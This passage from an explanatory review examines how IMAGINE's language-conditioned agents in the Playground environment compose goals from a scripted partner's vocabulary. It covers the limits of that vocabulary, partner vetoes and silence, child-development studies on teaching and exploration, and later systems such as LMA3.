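|---|---|---|---|
| "grasp" or "grow", then a color or "any", then a noun | 176 | 112 | 288 |
| "go", then a place | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| "grasp" or "grow", then two words such as "any red", then "thing" | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| All | 191 | 136 | 327 |

The total is one lower because the printed grammar produces 255 achievable goals, rather than the 256 stated in the paper. The first row reaches its limit of 288 exactly, because the partner uses two verbs, four words in the color position and 36 nouns (31 types of object and five categories), and 2 × 4 × 36 = 288. Once the agent has heard everything its partner will say, it has imagined every sentence of this kind that the partner's words allow.

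### A word the agents never heard

The missing word is "flower", but flowers are common in Playground. When the agent picks up a red one, the partner says it has grasped a red plant and a red living thing. The agent's object features also distinguish flowers from cactuses and roses. The agent can therefore see flowers and learn to handle them, but it has no goal specific to them.

Colas and colleagues withheld the word "flower" to test whether agents could work out its meaning. In "grasp red flower", the color is a clue. For "grasp any flower", the agent has to reason by elimination. If it knows the names of the other objects in the scene, the unfamiliar name must belong to the remaining one.

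The agents couldn't do this. After about 25,000 episodes, the reward function generalized well to the other four kinds of test goal but poorly to this one, and the policy failed on it too. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar word disturbs the agent's behavior, and a rough calculation supports them. If an agent ignored "flower" and grasped any red object, it would pick up the flower about 70% of the time in a scene with a red flower and two objects of random colors. The agents did badly, so the new word apparently interfered with their understanding of the rest of the sentence.

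Practice wouldn't fix this, because the policy can't learn from a reward function that can't detect success. The "oracle" variant gave agents all eight flower goals, yet its overall success rate was about the same as the heuristic's. These goals make up 12.5% of the test, so mastering them should have raised that rate noticeably. This evidence is indirect, because the paper doesn't break down the oracle's results by kind of goal.

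The partner could solve most of the problem by using the word "flower". After the agent heard "grasp red flower" once, it could treat "flower" as interchangeable with the other nouns and form each of the remaining seven flower goals by swapping one word in a sentence it already knew. The reward function would still need descriptions containing "flower" from many episodes to learn which objects the word refers to, but the partner wouldn't have to use it with every verb and color.

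### Patterns the agent can't build and sentences it can't interpret

Substitution doesn't change a sentence's structure, so an agent that knows "grasp red cat" and "go top left" can't join them with "and". It also can't produce "grasp any cat left of table" until it has heard a sentence of that form. Colas and colleagues point out in their 2022 proposal for Vygotskian agents that people can generate endless new sentences because human language is recursive: a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind. Playground's language isn't recursive, so its set of sentences is finite.

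A new pattern can add far more goals than a new word. Colas and colleagues suggest extending the language with "grasp any X left of Y". With 36 nouns for both X and Y, this pattern alone allows 1,296 sentences, about four times as many as the whole table above. One round of swapping nouns in a single example would produce 70 of them.

IMAGINE's reward function evaluates objects one at a time, so it can't test goals that depend on where two objects are. If the partner described such relations, the agent would gain more than a thousand new sentences but have no reliable way to pursue them as goals. Making the partner's language richer therefore doesn't necessarily expand the range of goals the agent can pursue.

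An uninterpretable goal is different from an impossible one. "Grow red lamp" is impossible, but the agent can test it by checking whether the lamp has changed size, and the correct answer is always no. "Go left right" is uninterpretable because there is no correct answer about whether the agent has achieved it. The reward function still returns a 0 or a 1, and the agent cannot tell that the number is meaningless. If the function happened to return 1 whenever the hand was on the left, the agent would learn to go left and count that as success.

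### Silence is not a prohibition

Sigaud and colleagues want people to be able to influence both which goals an autotelic agent can represent and which it selects. IMAGINE's partner mostly influences which goals the agent learns to represent. Sigaud and colleagues note that it does this by describing some interactions and not others. But the partner gives the agent no incentive to choose one goal over another.

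The partner can't make the agent choose a goal more often by describing it repeatedly, because the agent picks among its known goals with equal probability. The extra descriptions only give the reward function more examples to learn from.

The partner can therefore steer the agent mainly by leaving things out. For example, a partner that doesn't want the agent to grasp flies might never mention grasping them. But if the partner describes growing flies and grasping other things, the agent can still compose the goal "grasp blue fly" by itself.

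In the experiments, the partner withheld all four sentences about grasping flies, and the heuristic recreated them. Colas and colleagues were testing generalization, but the same design shows that a partner can do little to limit the agent's goals by withholding some descriptions.

The "flower" result suggests that never using the word "fly" would be more effective, but the agent would then lose the four goals about growing flies as well as the four about grasping them. Even without those goals, it would still pick up flies by accident or while pursuing "grasp any living thing".

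A partner could also try to keep "grasp" and "grow" from becoming interchangeable by never using both verbs with the same color and noun. In Playground, the partner could describe either grasping or growing for each combination, such as red cat or blue cow, but not both. Few people would track their own sentences this carefully.

The partner's silence already has another meaning in IMAGINE. When the partner doesn't mention a known goal, the agent concludes that it didn't achieve the goal, never that it shouldn't try.

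### Vetoes and corrections

In IMAGINE, the agent tells the partner which goal it is about to pursue, including goals it has imagined. The system could be extended to let the partner forbid a goal at that point, but the published version has no such reply.

A simple veto could be a set V of forbidden sentences that the agent removes from its imagined goals:

G_im ← G_im \ V

The agent would also have to remove forbidden goals from the candidates it uses for hindsight relabeling. Otherwise it could still train its policy on one it had reached by accident. Rules about whole categories would save the partner a lot of work. For instance, a single rule against growing furniture and supplies would remove 56 impossible goals from the 136 the agent imagined.

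A partner might veto a goal ("don't grow the tree"), meaning that the outcome is possible but unwelcome, or correct it ("lamps can't grow"), meaning that trying is pointless. IMAGINE's agents can't take in either kind of message. The closest thing they have is the negative description used in two of the experiments with a less attentive partner, which means only that something didn't happen in that episode.

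Sigaud and colleagues name feedback about goal selection as a question for future research. They also want agents to weigh their partner's suggestions against their own interests. The block-building agent in *Help Me Explore* instead immediately pursues any goal its tutor proposes. An agent that weighed suggestions could be more or less teachable, as children are. Sigaud and colleagues also report that when the share of tutor-led episodes varied from 0% to 100%, a moderate share worked best.

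Colas and colleagues say in their broader impact statement that IMAGINE makes it easier for people to intervene in a robot's learning, which they consider a key step toward safer and more explainable robots. Goals written as sentences do help, since a person can read "grow red tree" far more easily than a vector of 100 numbers. But reading a goal is useful for safety only if the person can also reject it, and a partner who leaves after the first tenth of training will never see most of the goals the agent chooses.

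### Guidance that also narrows

Colas and colleagues argue in the 2022 proposal that the goals an agent imagines inherit the partner's categories and sense of what deserves attention. In Playground, for example, the partner counts humans as animals and calls food and water "supplies". An agent that imagines "grow any plant" uses a category it got from the partner. If the partner instead grouped objects by whether they were edible or flammable, the agent would imagine different goals in the same room.

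Colas and colleagues argue that cultural knowledge makes a large search manageable, since someone who needs a knife can start in the kitchen. But it can also make people give up on promising ideas too early, as when the belief that the Sun circles the Earth delayed acceptance of the correct view. They want agents to test what they hear against their own experience and revise it. IMAGINE's agents do a little of this when they find out that food doesn't make plants grow, but they can't revise the categories themselves.

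Colas and colleagues cite a study by Bonawitz and others as evidence that teaching can limit exploration. According to the summary of that research in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, children who saw a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy played almost exclusively with that function, while children who saw no demonstration were more likely to discover the toy's other functions.

But a demonstration comes before the child acts, and a description comes afterward. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested whether this matters. They gave preschoolers a toy with four functions: a button that squeaked, a switch that turned on lights, a rope that raised a ladybug, and a periscope with a turtle inside. In some groups, the experimenter demonstrated a function. In others, the child explored until she found one, and the experimenter then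 briefly took the toy away. The experimenter either said that this was how the toy could be played with or said nothing informative. All the children then played alone. Each of the four groups in the table had 32 children.

| What the adult did | Share of play on the first function | Different kinds of action | Other functions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated a function and commented on it | 52% | 4.4 | 0.7 |
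| Let the child find a function and commented on it | 53% | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Demonstrated a function, then said she had to leave | 29% | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Let the child find a function, then said only "Super" | 43% | 6.1 | 1.0 |

Children who heard the comment spent a larger share of their time on the function it referred to (p = 0.003). But only the children who had also watched a demonstration tried fewer kinds of action than the rest (p = 0.006). After Zsoldos and Király corrected for two comparisons, the number of other functions found didn't differ significantly. A comment on the child's own discovery drew attention to it without clearly reducing exploration.

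This is encouraging for partners who describe, but the parallel to IMAGINE is loose because the children heard one comment and the agents hear thousands. The experimenter also went beyond description by telling the child how the toy could be used. And the researchers replaced ten children in the groups that explored first because they were too passive or couldn't find a function, compared with five in the demonstration groups, so the remaining explorers may have been slightly more adventurous to begin with. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups that explored first, whose variety of actions was similar (5.8 and 6.1).

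The adult's wording can matter too. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* cites research in which children copied unnecessary steps more faithfully when an adult presented them as the way "we" do something than when they were presented as the way one person always does it. Unlike a human partner, IMAGINE's scripted partner can't choose words that invite experiment, because all its sentences have the same form and the agent treats them all the same way.

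### Do the agents go beyond their partner?

In the IMAGINE paper, Colas and colleagues say they want imagination to push agents toward outcomes beyond those the partner knows. Sigaud and colleagues write that the agent can generate creative goals its tutor did not mention, where "creative" means new and appropriate. Whether an agent can go beyond its partner in this way depends on what "beyond" means.

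The agents go beyond what the partner has said. They learn to grow trees even though nobody tells them about it. They also do things the partner has no description for, such as carrying water to a lamp.

The imagined goals don't go beyond what the partner's words can express, because each one is a rearrangement of vocabulary the partner supplied. The agents eventually run out of rearrangements, as the count of 288 sentences shows.

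In these experiments, the agent's goals also don't go beyond what the partner knows. The partner's script sets out water for growing trees because its programmers knew what plants need, but the partner withholds this knowledge from the agent. Testing whether the agent's goals can go beyond the partner's knowledge would require a partner that didn't know plants could grow and therefore wouldn't set out water for them.

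The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the term "out-of-distribution" made a related point, but Colas and colleagues kept the term in their 2022 proposal. A year later, two of IMAGINE's creators, Colas and Oudeyer, were more critical. They and their coauthors on the LMA3 paper wrote that IMAGINE could generate only slight variations of its training goals because of its simple method of recombination, its lack of grounding and the limited generalization of its reward function.

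These judgments are compatible because a small change in words can require a large change in behavior. "Grow red tree" differs from "grasp red tree" by one word, but to achieve it the agent has to find water and bring it to the tree. "Grasp blue tree" also differs from "grasp red tree" by one word, but it requires almost the same movements. The later criticism is fair as a description of the sentences. The original claim is best supported by what the agents learned to do with plants, but it is less convincing as a claim about open-ended creativity, because nearly all the new skill comes from that one discovery.

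### Ways past the limit

The simplest solution is a partner who keeps introducing new words. Each new noun, like "flower", combines with the verbs and color words the agent already knows, so a few words a day could add many goals. But someone has to notice which words are missing, because the agent can't ask for them. A person watching it pick up flowers might not realize it had no name for them.

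Goals that aren't expressed in words aren't limited by vocabulary. DECSTR's agents learned to stack blocks before they heard any language, and an image can show an arrangement that would be tedious to describe. In the LMA3 paper, Colas and colleagues accept that fine movements are hard to put into words, and they suggest agents with several kinds of goals. These agents could use an attempt at one kind of goal to learn about another. An agent might try to reproduce an image and hear a sentence describing what it did, or the reverse. Such an agent could pursue a goal it had no name for. But it would still depend on the images or predicates it used, and its partner would find these goals harder to understand or influence than goals stated in sentences.

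A pretrained language model gives the partner a large vocabulary. LMA3's agents acquired goals such as "wield the knife" and "waste food", in words the text game never uses. A larger vocabulary helps only if some part of the system can recognize success. ELLM's agents, for example, can earn rewards only for behavior that their captioner can describe. LMA3 uses the same model to judge success, so it can consider almost any goal whose completion the model can recognize from the record of an episode.

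Replacing a scripted partner with a language model removes the limits of one programmer's vocabulary but introduces the habits and biases of the people who wrote and selected the training text. In the 2022 proposal, Colas and colleagues warn that language models can pass on false information and harmful stereotypes, and that agents relying on them could act on both. They want such models to fit the particular people and situations an agent serves.

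A large vocabulary also doesn't guarantee varied goals. To see how much separate runs of LMA3 differed, Colas and colleagues counted the goals that only one run found, across all versions of the agent. They also measured how much each of these goals differed in meaning from its nearest neighbor. The full version found more such goals than the reduced versions, both in number and as a share of everything it found, and they were more distinctive on average. But when the same model composed goals itself, nearly all were recipes.

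The difference may be that a description has to follow what the agent did, so varied behavior leads to varied descriptions. A model inventing goals isn't constrained this way and can keep returning to the most typical idea. If so, an agent could stay more diverse by exploring widely and having a model describe the results than by asking the model for ideas. This evidence comes from one small kitchen and a model from early 2023, so it's unclear whether much stronger models would also repeat ideas. Colas and colleagues suggest that future studies also measure how varied the agents' behavior is and ask people to judge how creative the skills are.

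An agent could also coin its own words. IMAGINE's agents could detect that some objects share features for which they have no noun. If an agent called these objects "blicks", it could insert the word into its patterns and get "grasp red blick" and "grow any blick". Invented labels can work well as goals. In the Doom experiments by Chan and colleagues, agents learned simple tasks as quickly with arbitrary codes as with language. The agent could also recognize a blick, because it would have defined the word by features it could check.

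If an agent coined the word "blick" for flowers, its partner wouldn't understand it, and so couldn't describe a blick or put one in the scene. Sigaud and colleagues write that words get a conventional meaning only through a social partner, and that the words IMAGINE's agents learn work more like separate labels than like parts of a system of symbols. "Blick" would become useful to both sides only if the agent could show the partner what it meant and the partner either started using it or replied that people call those things flowers.

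Finally, an agent could write its goals as short programs, like the ones Davidson and colleagues used to represent people's games. A program that checks whether the hand is holding an object of a certain type needs no word for that type. Programs can also count, combine conditions and refer to earlier events, and each one includes a test of whether its goal has been met. Using programs would deal with both missing patterns and goals the agent can't interpret. The basic operations available to the programs would then limit the agent's goals. For example, the agent can't write a goal about left and right if it has no operation that detects whether one object is to the left of another and can't build one from the objects' coordinates.
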